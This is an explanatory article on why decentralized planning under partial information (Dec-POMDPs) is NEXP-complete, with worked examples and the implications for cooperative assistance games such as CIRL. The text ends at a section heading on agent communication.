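# How hard it is to plan jointly with partial information, and what that means for AI assistants

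## Stating the problem: the models and the complexity classes

Decentralized planning under partial information means choosing in advance how several agents should act when they share a goal but observe different things. Examples include two robots pushing one box, spacecraft on a joint mission, and radio stations sharing a channel. Each agent must act on its own observations, but the result depends on what all of them do.

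Some proposals for safe AI describe the ideal assistant in these terms. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a person and a robot as a team with one shared reward, which only the person knows. Its ideal is the pair of policies that earns the team the most reward. Such an assistant is one half of the solution to a decentralized planning problem, so how hard these problems are to solve directly affects whether anyone could build it.

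The economist Roy Radner asked in 1962 how the members of a team should decide when they share a payoff but hold different information. In 1985, John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans studied the computational complexity of such decisions when each member decides only once. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first appeared in 2000) extended the analysis to decisions made over time.

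### One room, three models

A person and a robot are moving a heavy table across a room. The table stands on its side between them, so the person sees only the north half of the floor and the robot's camera covers only the south half. Children and a dog wander through, so at any moment each half is either clear or blocked. At every step the person and the robot each push or wait, and they have no time to talk.

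The table moves only if both push. A joint push earns the team 10 points if the floor is clear and loses it 20 if something is in the way. A lone push scrapes the floor and loses the team 4 points. If both wait, nothing happens. The example has a single decision, made just after both have looked, and each half of the floor is clear with probability 0.8, independently of the other.

Suppose first that one controller moves both ends of the table and sees the whole room through a ceiling camera. This is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which one agent sees the full state of the world, and the next state depends, with known probabilities, only on the current state and the action. The controller tries to maximize the expected sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. Finding the best policy is routine. The planner works out the best action and its value for every state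 at the last step, then uses those values to find the best actions at the step before, and so on back to the start. The controller pushes both ends exactly when both halves of the room are clear, which happens 64% of the time, and earns an average of 6.4 points per decision.

Now let the ceiling camera fail, so that the controller still moves both ends but sees only the north half. The problem becomes a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The controller can no longer act on the state, so it acts on a belief: a probability distribution over the states, which it updates by Bayes' rule after each observation. If b is the old belief, a the action and o the new observation, then the new belief in state s′ is proportional to

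Σₛ b(s) · P(s, a, s′) · O(s, a, s′, o),

where P gives the probability of moving from s to s′ and O the probability of observing o on the way. With the north half clear, the controller still gives the south half a 20% chance of being blocked. Pushing is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. The controller pushes whenever the north half is clear and averages 3.2.

In the third version nobody commands both ends. The person decides for the north end on the strength of the north half, and the robot for the south end on the strength of the south half. This is a decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, the longer journal version of the same work, write the two-agent case as a tuple ⟨S, A₁, A₂, P, R, Ω₁, Ω₂, O, T, K⟩:

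- S is a finite set of states, one of them the start. In the room a state records which halves are clear and how far the table has moved.
- A₁ and A₂ are the two agents' sets of actions, here push and wait for each.
- P(s, a₁, a₂, s′) is the probability that the pair of actions a₁, a₂ takes the room from state s to state s′.
- R(s, a₁, a₂, s′) is the reward. It is a single number that counts for both agents, which is what makes the problem cooperative.
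- Ω₁ and Ω₂ are the sets of possible observations, here clear and blocked for each agent's own half.
- O(s, a₁, a₂, s′, o₁, o₂) is the probability that the first agent observes o₁ and the second o₂ after that move.
- T is the horizon. Bernstein and colleagues keep it smaller than the number of states, a restriction that makes their hardness results stronger and that their upper bounds need.
- K is a threshold. It turns the search for the best plan into a question with a yes or no answer: can the team expect a total reward of at least K?

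With one agent instead of two, the tuple describes a POMDP, or an MDP if the agent's observation always reveals the state. The decentralized MDP is an intermediate case in which the two agents' combined observations reveal the whole state. The room is almost a decentralized MDP, but neither party observes how far the table has moved.

For the single decision, each party has four possible rules: always push, never push, push if clear, and push if blocked. The best of the sixteen pairs has both parties push when their own half is clear, which earns 5.12 points. The shortfall from 6.4 comes entirely from the 32% of occasions when one half is clear and the other is blocked, so one party pushes alone. Neither party has a rule that removes this loss, because the person cannot make the north end's action depend on the south half.

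When planning over several steps, an agent in a POMDP only needs to carry forward a belief about the state. In a Dec-POMDP, the person also has to predict whether the robot will push, which depends on what the robot has observed so far. The robot's policy likewise has to suit what the person may have observed.

### Counting the policies

Because old observations can matter, a policy in a Dec-POMDP assigns an action to every sequence of observations the agent might have had. It can be drawn as a tree whose root is the first action, which the agent takes before observing anything. At each step the tree splits into two branches, one for clear and one for blocked, and each branch leads to the next action. The tree doesn't need branches for past actions, because the agent can work them out from the tree and the observations. A randomized joint policy can't do better than the best deterministic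 pair, because its value is an average of the values of deterministic pairs.

With a horizon of 5, the tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 places where the agent must choose. With two actions at each place, there are 2^31 different trees, a little over two billion. A joint policy is one tree for the person and one for the robot, so there are 2^62 joint policies, about 4.6 × 10^18. A computer that checked a billion joint policies a second would need about 146 years to check them all.

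Adding one more step gives each tree 63 choices and the team 2^126 joint policies, and the same computer would need about 10^21 years. In general, an agent with |A| actions and |Ω| observations has |A|^N policies, where N = 1 + |Ω| + |Ω|² + … + |Ω|^(T−1) is the number of choices in its tree. N grows exponentially with the horizon T, so the number of policies grows doubly exponentially. Checking one given pair of policies takes far less computation. At horizon 5, it means adding up the rewards over 341 combinations of what the person and the robot may have observed.

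Having many policies to choose from does not by itself make a problem hard. The POMDP controller chooses among trees of the same shape, and even an MDP has exponentially many policies, yet backward calculation finds the best one without listing the others. Whether a similar shortcut exists for two agents is a question for complexity theory.

### Assistance games

An assistance game is a cooperative game in which a human and an assistant share a reward but only the human knows what it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A CIRL game consists of the world states, the human's and the robot's actions, the transition probabilities, a set Θ of possible goal parameters, a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) that depends on the parameter, a starting distribution over states and parameters, and a discount factor that weights later rewards. At the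 start, a goal parameter θ is drawn at random, and only the human observes it. From then on, both observe the state and each other's actions. In the room, θ could represent whether the person wants the table by the window or by the door. The game is a Dec-POMDP if θ is counted as a part of the state that never changes, because two agents then share one reward but have different observations. It is unusually easy to solve for a Dec-POMDP because θ is the only thing the human knows and the assistant does not, which allowed Hadfield-Menell and colleagues to reduce the search for the best pair of policies to a POMDP. If the assistant and the human also see different parts of the world, as they do across the upturned table, the game is a partially observable assistance game.

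### Three tasks that share a model

Saying that an assistant "solves" such a game can mean any of three things, which differ in what the planner controls and what it knows about the human.

A planner may look for the optimal joint policy, choosing a policy for each party and assuming that both will follow them. In the room, the optimal joint policy is the pair of push-if-clear rules, worth 5.12. The complexity results for Dec-POMDPs concern the task of finding such a policy.

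Alternatively, the human's policy is given, and the planner looks for the assistant's best response, the policy that scores highest when paired with it. The human is then part of the environment, which leaves a single-agent problem. Best responses can be far from optimal. If the person never pushes, the robot does best never to push either, since pushing alone only loses points. The same holds for the person if the robot never pushes. Each policy is a best response to the other, but together they earn no reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a related point about inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from someone's behaviour. It amounts to a best response to a human who acts as if no robot were there, and they show that this pairing is in general not optimal.

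Coordinating with a partner whose policy is unknown is a separate problem. Suppose the south half is clear, and the robot assigns probability q to a person who pushes when the north half is clear and 1 − q to a person who never pushes. Pushing is worth 11.2q − 4 on average and waiting −3.2q, so the robot should push only if q is above about 0.28. This threshold applies to the robot's belief about its partner, so neither the optimal joint policy nor any single best response contains it. Coordination can fail even with a partner who is certain to play optimally, if there are several optimal pairs of policies. For example, when a table fits through a door after a turn in either direction, two good movers who pick different directions get stuck.

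Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say explicitly that computing an optimal pair is not the same as solving the game. The optimal pair is the best that the human and robot could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ, but a real assistant has no such prior arrangement with the human. So anyone who defines an assistant as half of an optimal pair must explain why the human would play the other half, as well as how to compute the pair.

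### The complexity classes

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the size n of the input. For planning, the input is the description of the model, including its tables of probabilities and rewards. The classes contain yes/no problems, which is why the Dec-POMDP tuple includes a threshold K. Finding the best plan is at least as hard as deciding whether some plan reaches K.

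P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in at most about n^k steps for an input of size n, where k is a constant.

NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026), Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows how to find one significantly faster than by trying every group.

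RP, randomized polynomial time, lies between P and NP. A problem is in RP if some fast algorithm that flips coins never returns "yes" wrongly, and returns "yes" at least half the time when that is the right answer. Repeated runs make the chance of missing a "yes" as small as one wants. One example is deciding whether a formula made of additions and multiplications can ever be non-zero. The algorithm plugs in random numbers, and a single non-zero result proves that it can. An argument that rules out fast deterministic algorithms may not rule out fast randomized ones, so hardness results meant to exclude both rest on the assumption that RP and NP differ.

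PSPACE allows any amount of time but only a polynomial amount of memory. EXP allows time up to 2^(n^k), and NEXP is related to EXP as NP is to P: its "yes" answers have proofs, possibly exponentially long ones, that a computer can check in exponential time. Two policy trees written out in full are a proof of that sort. Each class contains the one before it:

P ⊆ RP ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP.

Theorists place a problem on this ladder using reductions, which are quick translations of every instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer, so that anyone who can solve B can solve A. B is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that finite-horizon planning is P-complete for MDPs and PSPACE-complete for POMDPs. Bernstein and colleagues proved that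 it is NEXP-complete for Dec-POMDPs with two or more agents.

These hardness results concern the worst case. They mean that no method is fast on every instance, assuming the relevant classes really differ. They don't establish how many instances are hard, or whether a given real situation is one of them. Fortnow remarks in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that good tools now solve or closely approximate many practical instances of NP-complete problems, and he treats NP-completeness as "a starting point to try other approaches". It is less clear how far that experience carries over to NEXP-hard problems.

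### Which classes are known to differ

Theorists have proved that P differs from EXP. The proof uses diagonalization. An exponential-time program can simulate any polynomial-time program on that program's own code and then give the opposite answer, so no polynomial-time program computes the same thing. NEXP contains EXP, so P differs from NEXP too. Dec-POMDPs are therefore provably intractable in the worst case. No one has proved this for any NP-complete problem, or even for POMDPs, without an unproved assumption.

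P ≠ NP, RP ≠ NP and EXP ≠ NEXP are conjectures that most theorists believe. RP lies between P and NP, so a proof that RP ≠ NP would also prove P ≠ NP. A proof that EXP ≠ NEXP would do the same, by an argument called padding. Padding adds exponentially many blanks to an input, so that exponential time in the old length becomes polynomial time in the new one. P = NP would therefore imply EXP = NEXP. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*, so the other two conjectures were also unproved.

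The date matters because AI systems settled many old questions in the field that autumn. In October OpenAI released, among hundreds of other results, a proof that randomness adds no power to algorithms with only logarithmic memory. This question is a small-memory counterpart of the one about P and RP, and the proof does not settle the polynomial-time version. Fortnow judged in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that nothing in the release brought P versus NP closer to being resolved.

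Later that month OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, as did Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The hypothesis said that 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem of satisfying a logical formula with n variables, needs at least 2^(cn) time for some constant c above zero. This result is more relevant to joint planning because it yields a slightly faster way to simulate any guess-and-check computation. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives a bound of 2^O(T (log log T)³/√(log T)) ordinary steps for simulating T steps of guessing and checking. For a problem in NEXP, T is itself about 2^(n^k), so the saving divides the exponent by only about n^(k/2), and the running time stays doubly exponential. The result is even less relevant in practice, since Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm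 is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

In November both companies proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP for computation that uses only additions and multiplications. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this does not separate P from NP, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than general computation.

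Experts interpret the results differently. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%. It had dropped from 97% to 95% when the exponential time hypothesis was refuted. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that he felt a proof was not far off. Fortnow does not expect to see one in his lifetime, from people or machines.

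Dec-POMDPs are intractable whether or not P = NP. A proof that P ≠ NP would not change how hard they are. If P = NP, then EXP = NEXP, and the worst-case time needed to find an optimal joint policy would drop from doubly to singly exponential. It would still not be polynomial, because P is known to differ from EXP.

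## Why planning for two partly informed agents is NEXP-complete

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1982 that a simple decision problem for two separately informed decision makers is NP-complete. They later noted that decentralized control over time must therefore be at least NP-hard, but how much harder remained open. Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2000 that it is NEXP-complete for any fixed number of agents above one, if the horizon is smaller than the number of states.

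The proof combines an upper bound, which shows that the problem is in NEXP, with a lower bound, which shows that every problem in NEXP reduces to it.

### The upper bound

For a Dec-POMDP, a joint policy that reaches the threshold K proves that the answer is "yes". To place the problem in NEXP, Bernstein and colleagues had to show that a computer can write down and check such a policy in exponential time.

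The policy must first be short enough to write down. It assigns an action to every history of observations, and because the horizon is smaller than the number of states |S|, every history contains fewer than |S| observations. An agent with |Ω| ≥ 2 possible observations therefore has fewer than |Ω|^|S| histories. This bound is exponential in the size of the input, since the input's tables list every state and observation.

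Once both policies are fixed, the Dec-POMDP becomes a POMDP with a given policy, in which a single controller receives both observations and takes both actions. The computer calculates the belief that follows each of the exponentially many sequences of paired observations, adds up the expected rewards from the last step back to the first, and compares the total with K. This takes exponential time.

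The argument depends on the limit on the horizon. The input gives the horizon as a number, which can be far larger than the space needed to write it. A horizon of 1,000,000 takes only 20 binary digits, but with two possible observations the policy tree would have 2^1,000,000 − 1 places to choose an action. A policy that large can't be written down in time exponential in the length of the input. Long horizons make planning harder even for MDPs, the easiest model. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) proved in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* that computing an optimal policy for an MDP is EXP-complete when the horizon is a binary number of any size. The lower bound for Dec-POMDPs doesn't need the limit, because the general problem includes all the short-horizon cases.

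### The tiling problem

The lower bound starts from a puzzle already known to be NEXP-complete. The puzzle has a set of tile types, a grid of n by n cells, and two lists of rules. One list covers which types may sit side by side, and the other covers which may sit one above the other. Cell (i, j) is in column i and row j, counting from (0, 0) in the upper left corner. That corner must hold a particular type, t₀. The problem is to decide whether there is a consistent tiling, which is a way to fill the whole grid without breaking a rule.

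The puzzle is hard because its description is much shorter than its answer. The input gives n in binary, so about 100 binary digits can describe a grid with 10^60 cells. A grid that size can record an exponentially long computation. Each row represents the computer's memory at one moment, the rules force each row to follow from the one above, and the freedom to choose tiles represents the computer's guesses.

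To prove the lower bound, Bernstein and colleagues had to turn any such puzzle into a Dec-POMDP whose description is about as short as the puzzle's own. A Dec-POMDP with one state per cell would be far too large, so their construction works like a detective questioning two suspects in separate rooms. The detective asks each suspect about one randomly chosen detail and compares the answers, without ever hearing the whole story. If the suspects are certain to pass whatever they are asked, they must have a single coherent story. Bernstein and colleagues connect their theorem with a similar 1991 result by Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in which a checker with modest computing power verifies answers to NEXP problems by questioning two powerful provers who cannot talk to each other.

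### The tiling game

In the Dec-POMDP version, the environment plays the detective. It picks two cells at random, (i₁, j₁) for agent 1 and (i₂, j₂) for agent 2, by flipping a coin for each binary digit. Each agent sees only the digits of its own cell, and neither has anything to do but wait. If n is a power of two, this takes 4 log₂ n steps. Then each agent names a tile type for its cell, and the environment makes four checks:

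- **Same cell:** if the agents hold the same cell, they must name the same tile.
- **Corner:** if agent 1 holds (0, 0), it must name t₀.
- **Side by side:** if agent 2's cell is directly to the right of agent 1's, the rules must allow the two tiles in that order.
- **Above and below:** if agent 2's cell is directly below agent 1's, the rules must allow that pair too.

The team gets 0 if every check that applies comes out right, and −1 otherwise.

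The state cannot store the two cells, since there are n⁴ possible pairs. It holds only what the checks need, in six small automata, which are machines with a few internal states that read one digit at a time. One stores the last digit and another counts the digits so far. The other four track whether the cells are equal, whether agent 1 is in the corner, whether agent 2 is directly to the right of agent 1, and whether agent 2 is directly below agent 1.

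Checking adjacency with so little memory depends on the order of the digits. The environment alternates between i₁ and i₂, starting with the least significant digit of each, and then does the same for j₁ and j₂. Suppose the columns are 3 and 4, or 011 and 100 in binary. From right to left, the pairs of digits are (1,0), (1,0), (0,1). Whenever the second number is one more than the first, the pairs consist of any number of (1,0)s, then one (0,1), then only equal digits. An automaton can recognize this pattern without remembering either number. For cells side by side, it then only has to confirm that the row digits match.

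The number of states in the six combined automata grows polynomially with log n, so the Dec-POMDP stays small. For a grid with side 2^100, the game consists of 400 coin flips and one choice of tile. The horizon of 4 log₂ n also satisfies the theorem's condition, because the counter alone has 4 log₂ n + 1 states.

It remains to show that the team can get an average reward of 0 exactly when a consistent tiling exists. If one exists, both agents can memorize it in advance, and each can name the tile it assigns to their cell. Their answers then pass every check for every pair of cells, so the reward is always 0.

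Conversely, suppose some joint policy averages 0. No reward is positive, and each pair of cells comes up with probability 1/n⁴, so a single failing pair would pull the average below 0, and every pair must therefore pass. The same-cell check then guarantees that the two agents agree on the tile for each cell, so their policies describe a single tiling. The corner and neighbour checks guarantee that this tiling breaks no rule.

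With the threshold K set to 0, the Dec-POMDP and the puzzle always have the same answer. A fast algorithm for Dec-POMDPs would therefore solve every tiling puzzle fast, and so every problem in NEXP. This argument shows that exactly optimal plans are hard to find, but not whether near-optimal ones are, because a policy that fails on a single pair of cells loses only 1/n⁴ on average.

### A two-by-two grid

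Suppose a two-by-two grid is tiled in two colours, the upper left cell must be white, and neighbours must differ. The only consistent tiling is a checkerboard, with white at (0,0) and (1,1) and black at (1,0) and (0,1). Four coin flips pick one of 16 equally likely ordered pairs of cells. If both agents follow the checkerboard, no pair fails and the team averages 0.

Now suppose agent 2 alone gets one cell wrong and names black at (1,1). Nothing changes in the 12 pairs where it holds another cell. These are the other four:

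| Agent 1's cell | Agent 1 names | Agent 2 names at (1,1) | Check that applies | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | white | black | corner | 0 |
| (1,0) | black | black | above and below | −1 |
| (0,1) | black | black | side by side | −1 |
| (1,1) | white | black | same cell | −1 |

Three of the 16 pairs fail, so the expected reward is −3/16. If agent 1 makes the same mistake, the agents agree about (1,1) but still break the rules for its two neighbours, so the expected reward is −2/16.

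Some puzzles have no solution. In one, the corner must still be white, but any tile to the right of another must be black and any tile below another must be white. The cell (1,1) is to the right of (0,1) and below (1,0), so it would have to be both colours. The agents do best by choosing one colour for it and failing on a single pair, for an average of −1/16.

A single controller that saw both cells would always earn 0, because it would need only a pair of tiles that fit those two cells, not a consistent tiling. For example, it would name black at (1,1) when the other cell was (0,1) and white when the other cell was (1,0).

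### Where the hardness comes from

Agent 2 can't do what the single controller does because it doesn't know which cell agent 1 has seen. Its tile for (1,1) has to suit whatever agent 1 would name at (1,1), at (0,1) and at (1,0). Each of those tiles has to suit agent 2's choices for other cells, and so on across the grid. In general, the action an agent takes after one history of observations has to suit the action its partner would take after every history the partner might have had. These constraints link the choices together, and in the worst case the planner has to solve for all of them at once.

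A single agent with incomplete observations avoids this by keeping a belief about the state. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains why that is not enough for two agents and gives a small example. Two rescuers each receive a private signal about which of two doors hides a victim, and each signal is right 80% of the time. The team earns 10 if both enter the right door, loses 10 if both enter the wrong one, and loses 20 if they split up.

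A rescuer whose signal points left believes with 80% confidence that the victim is on the left, but the best choice of door also depends on what the partner does. If the partner always goes left, going left is worth 6 on average and going right is worth −20. If the partner always goes right, going left is worth −20 and going right is worth −6, so the rescuer should go right even though the victim is probably on the left.

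The best joint policy in this version is for both rescuers to ignore their signals and enter a door agreed in advance, which averages 0. Following the signals averages −0.4. If the penalty for splitting up is only 2, following the signals becomes the best policy and averages 5.36. Someone who saw both signals and directed both rescuers would average 6 in either version.

So a rescuer needs beliefs about both the world and what the partner has observed. The partner's actions depend in turn on beliefs about what the rescuer has observed, and so on without end. Garrido-Merchán notes that no finite summary of an agent's history is enough in general.

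The same difference explains why POMDPs need less memory to solve. A POMDP policy can be as large as one agent's policy in a Dec-POMDP, but the planner never has to store it all at once. It can explore the tree of histories one branch at a time, find the best action at each point, keep its value and discard the rest. This works because the best action on one branch doesn't depend on what the agent would do on another. With a short horizon, the planner needs only polynomial memory.

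With two agents, the same history of agent 1 appears in many branches, each with a different history for agent 2. Agent 1 can't tell these branches apart, so it must act the same way in all of them. A planner that discarded each branch after finishing it could not enforce this.

### Agents who together see everything

In the tiling game, neither agent learns how the two cells are related. A Dec-MDP does not allow this, because the agents' combined observations must reveal the whole state. In 2000 Bernstein and colleagues therefore added a third agent that sees everything but has only one action available, so it cannot affect the game. With this change they proved that Dec-MDPs with three or more agents are NEXP-complete. For two agents they could prove only PSPACE-hardness, and they thought it possible that planning for two agents was easier than planning for three.

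They are not. In the 2002 journal version, Bernstein and colleagues proved that the two-agent case is NEXP-complete too. The difficulty was one of timing. Suppose an agent could see how the cells were related before it named a tile. On the impossible grid above, agent 2 could name black at (1,1) when its cell was to the right of agent 1's and white when it was below, and the team would earn 0 with no consistent tiling. The new game therefore works out the relation only after both agents have answered. It has five phases:

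1. **Select.** The environment picks one binary digit of each agent's future cell at random and fixes its value.
2. **Generate.** It reveals the cells digit by digit, as before, and forgets every digit except the two it selected.
3. **Query.** Each agent names a tile.
4. **Echo.** Each agent repeats the digits of its cell, and the automata work out from these how the cells are related.
5. **Test.** The environment checks the tiles and pays 0 or −1.

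An agent might try to avoid a check by echoing the wrong cell. The environment can detect this only at the digit it has kept, and since this is a Dec-MDP, at least one agent must be able to see that digit. The environment therefore shows each agent's recorded digit only to its partner, so neither agent knows which of its own digits the environment will check. Any lie has some chance of losing a point, and even a tiny chance brings the average below 0, so a policy that averages 0 must always echo truthfully.

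If agent 1 sees a digit of agent 2's cell that differs from its own, it knows that they hold different cells and that it no longer has to give the same answer. Bernstein and colleagues therefore reconstruct the tiling only from answers an agent gives when the digit it sees matches its own, since its partner might then hold the same cell. In these cases the two agents must agree on every cell. These cases also cover every rule, because neighbouring cells have the same row or column number and so always have a digit in common.

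The two-agent result matters for assistants because it shows that joint planning can be hard even when nothing is hidden from the team as a whole. If a person and a robot can see the whole room between them, their planning problem is still NEXP-complete in the worst case, because each has to act before learning what the other sees.

### Infinite horizons

With an infinite horizon, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer on every instance, however long it runs. This is true even of POMDPs.

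The proof for POMDPs builds on an older result about probabilistic automata, which move between states at random as they read a string of symbols. No algorithm can decide for every such automaton whether some string leads it to an accepting state with probability above a given threshold. An agent that observes nothing faces a similar problem, because it has to commit to a sequence of actions in advance, and those actions correspond to the symbols in the string. Since the sequence can be any length, a search that has found no good sequence can never rule out that a longer one would work.

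A POMDP is a Dec-POMDP with one agent, so the result also holds for Dec-POMDPs. Bernstein and colleagues extend it to two-agent Dec-MDPs by adding a dummy agent that sees the state but can't affect it. *Decentralized Planning Using Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2025) strengthens the result by showing that maximizing the chance of reaching a target state is undecidable even when each agent sees its own part of the state completely.

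Assistance games usually have an infinite horizon but discount later rewards, so a planner can approximate a solution by stopping once the remaining rewards are too small to matter. With a discount factor of 0.95, everything after the 90th step adds at most 1% of the largest possible total. The truncated problem is a Dec-POMDP with a horizon of 90, where an agent with two possible observations at each step has about 10^27 decision points in its policy tree.

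### How this compares with planning for one agent

| Model | What the agents see | Horizon below the number of states | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | One agent sees the whole state | P-complete | P-complete |
| POMDP | One agent sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable |
| Dec-MDP, two or more agents | Together they see the whole state | NEXP-complete | Undecidable |
| Dec-POMDP, two or more agents | Even together they may not see the whole state | NEXP-complete | Undecidable |

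The gap between the first two rows is already large. According to *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026), planning for an MDP with at most K states, K actions and K steps takes on the order of K⁴ operations. For K = 100 that is 100 million, which a laptop can do in about a second. By contrast, exact planning for POMDPs is PSPACE-hard even if the observations have no random noise. The observations in the tiling game are also noise-free, so better sensors would not remove the worst case if each agent still saw only its own part of the state.

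In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, the source of the P and PSPACE results, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that planning for a POMDP agent with no observations is easier, NP-complete, because the plan is just a list of actions. They also found that, for POMDPs in general, there is most likely no way to carry out an optimal policy using polynomial time and memory while the agent acts, even after unlimited computation beforehand. The same limit applies to Dec-POMDPs, which include POMDPs as a special case. A developer with enough computing power to find the optimal assistant might therefore still be unable to run it.

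### What the theorem rules out

The theorem rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for Dec-POMDPs without relying on any unproved assumption. The worst-case time must be at least 2^(n^c) for some constant c above zero, because otherwise every problem in EXP could be solved faster than the time hierarchy theorem allows. No such lower bound has been proved for POMDPs, since P could still equal PSPACE.

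Assuming EXP ≠ NEXP, no algorithm solves every Dec-POMDP in exponential time, meaning within 2^(n^k) steps for any fixed k. In 2000 Bernstein and colleagues wrote that the worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time, which is roughly the time needed to try every joint policy. In the abstract of their 2002 version, they made the more careful claim that it takes superexponential time if EXP ≠ NEXP. The assumption does not rule out a running time of 2^(n^(log n)), which is more than exponential but far less than doubly exponential.

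The theorem also limits how much POMDP software can help. A quick translation of every Dec-POMDP into a POMDP of similar size would put all of NEXP inside PSPACE, so, as Garrido-Merchán points out, none exists unless PSPACE, EXP and NEXP are the same class. Exact translations exist, but they can produce POMDPs exponentially larger than the original problem. A translation can stay small for a restricted class of Dec-POMDPs if the tiling game cannot be built within that class.

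## Finding structure that makes a cooperative problem easier

The tiling game is hard because each agent sees only its own cell, the reward depends on both answers, and the agents cannot talk. A cooperative problem without one of these features may be much easier. A planner can classify a problem by asking who observes what, whose actions affect whose state, and what the agents can tell each other and at what penalty. Every problem in an easy class is easy, but a problem in a hard class may still be easy, because a class is called hard based on its worst case.

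### Who observes what

If every agent sees the whole state, nobody has private information. Each agent can work out what the others will do, so the team can plan like a single agent in an MDP, and the problem is P-complete. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) also proves that planning is NP-complete if no agent observes anything, as it is for a single agent.

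A team could therefore make its planning easier by switching off its sensors, but it would usually earn less. In the room with the table, the best plan for two parties with their sensors off is never to push, which earns 0 instead of 5.12.

The hard cases lie between these extremes, where the agents see different things. These problems are NEXP-complete even if the agents' combined observations reveal the whole state. That property can still lower the complexity class when the agents also have little effect on each other.

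### Whose actions affect whose state

Goldman and Zilberstein (2011; first published in 2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, use the example of two robots that have to meet on a grid. Each robot knows its own position but can't see the other, and a move sometimes fails. The state splits into two parts, s₁ and s₂, one for each robot's position. The problem has independent transitions if each part changes only in response to its own robot:

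P(s₁′, s₂′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂) = P₁(s₁′ | s₁, a₁) · P₂(s₂′ | s₂, a₂).

The problem has independent observations if what each robot observes also depends only on its own part of the state and its own action. Transitions would no longer be independent if both robots could push the same obstacle from opposite sides, nor would observations if one robot's flashlight could light up the other's surroundings.

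Planning is NP-complete if transitions and observations are both independent and the agents' combined observations reveal the state. Goldman and Zilberstein show that each agent then knows its own part of the state exactly and doesn't need to remember how it got there. If the agents are two robots, for example, the second has influenced nothing that the first has seen, so the first robot's history gives it no information about where the second is. The first robot can only estimate the second's location from the time and from the second's policy, which both robots know in advance.

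A policy is therefore a table with one action for each position and time step. On a 10 by 10 grid with a horizon of 20, the table has 2,000 entries. A policy that could depend on any sequence of positions would need about 10^40 entries. The two agents' tables are short enough to write down and check in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP. The problem is still NP-hard because the tables have to be chosen together, which is hard even when each agent decides only once.

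The room belongs to this class if each half of the floor changes independently of the other and neither party sees the other push. A planner can leave the table's position out of the state, since it affects neither the rewards nor what anyone sees. But if the dog can run from the north half to the south half, what the person saw a moment ago is evidence about what the robot sees now. The person may then need to remember it, and the NP-completeness result no longer applies. Goldman and Zilberstein left open whether independence lowers the complexity class when part of the state is hidden from the whole team.

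Many cooperative tasks have a definite goal, such as meeting or assembling a machine, but a goal alone does not make planning easier. Goldman and Zilberstein add to the tiling game a goal state that the agents reach only if their answers pass the checks. The game remains as hard as before, so goal-oriented Dec-MDPs are NEXP-complete.

A goal does help if transitions and observations are independent. With a single goal and equal costs for all actions, each robot should take the quickest route to its own part of the goal. Two single-agent plans then solve the problem, which is P-complete. With several possible meeting places, a robot that has had bad luck on the way to one might do better to switch to another, even though its partner wouldn't know. If switching never helps, the planner can solve for each meeting place separately and pick the best, and the problem is still P-complete.

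*Complexity of Decentralized Control* (Allen and Zilberstein, 2009) examines agents that are almost independent. If each agent sees its own part of the state, and transitions, observations and rewards are all independent, the problem splits into separate single-agent problems and is P-complete. If only the reward is joint, the problem is NP-complete, as with the two robots. If rewards are independent but transitions and observations are not, it is NEXP-complete. One agent's action can then still affect the other's reward by changing the state the other ends up in.

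Allen and Zilberstein found two more classes of problems that look simple but are NEXP-complete. In both, each agent sees its own part of the state exactly, and the team's reward is the sum of the agents' separate rewards.

- In event-driven problems, the result of one agent's action can depend on whether the other has already done something. For example, one robot may be unable to finish a job until the other has prepared the site. These problems are NEXP-complete if the number of such dependencies can grow in proportion to the number of states. They drop to NP if it grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, which is about 20 for a million states.
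- In problems with state-dependent actions, the agents affect each other only by changing which actions are available. Allen and Zilberstein's example is two people who ignore each other but share one rowboat for crossing a stream. If one of them takes it across, the other can't use it.

The proofs recreate the tiling game by recording each agent's answers in the other agent's state, where they affect the actions it can take or the rewards it can get later. An interaction over a single rowboat is easy to plan around, but a problem in the same class can contain many such interactions. Allen and Zilberstein note that specialized methods have solved interesting problems of both kinds in reasonable time.

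### What the agents can tell each other

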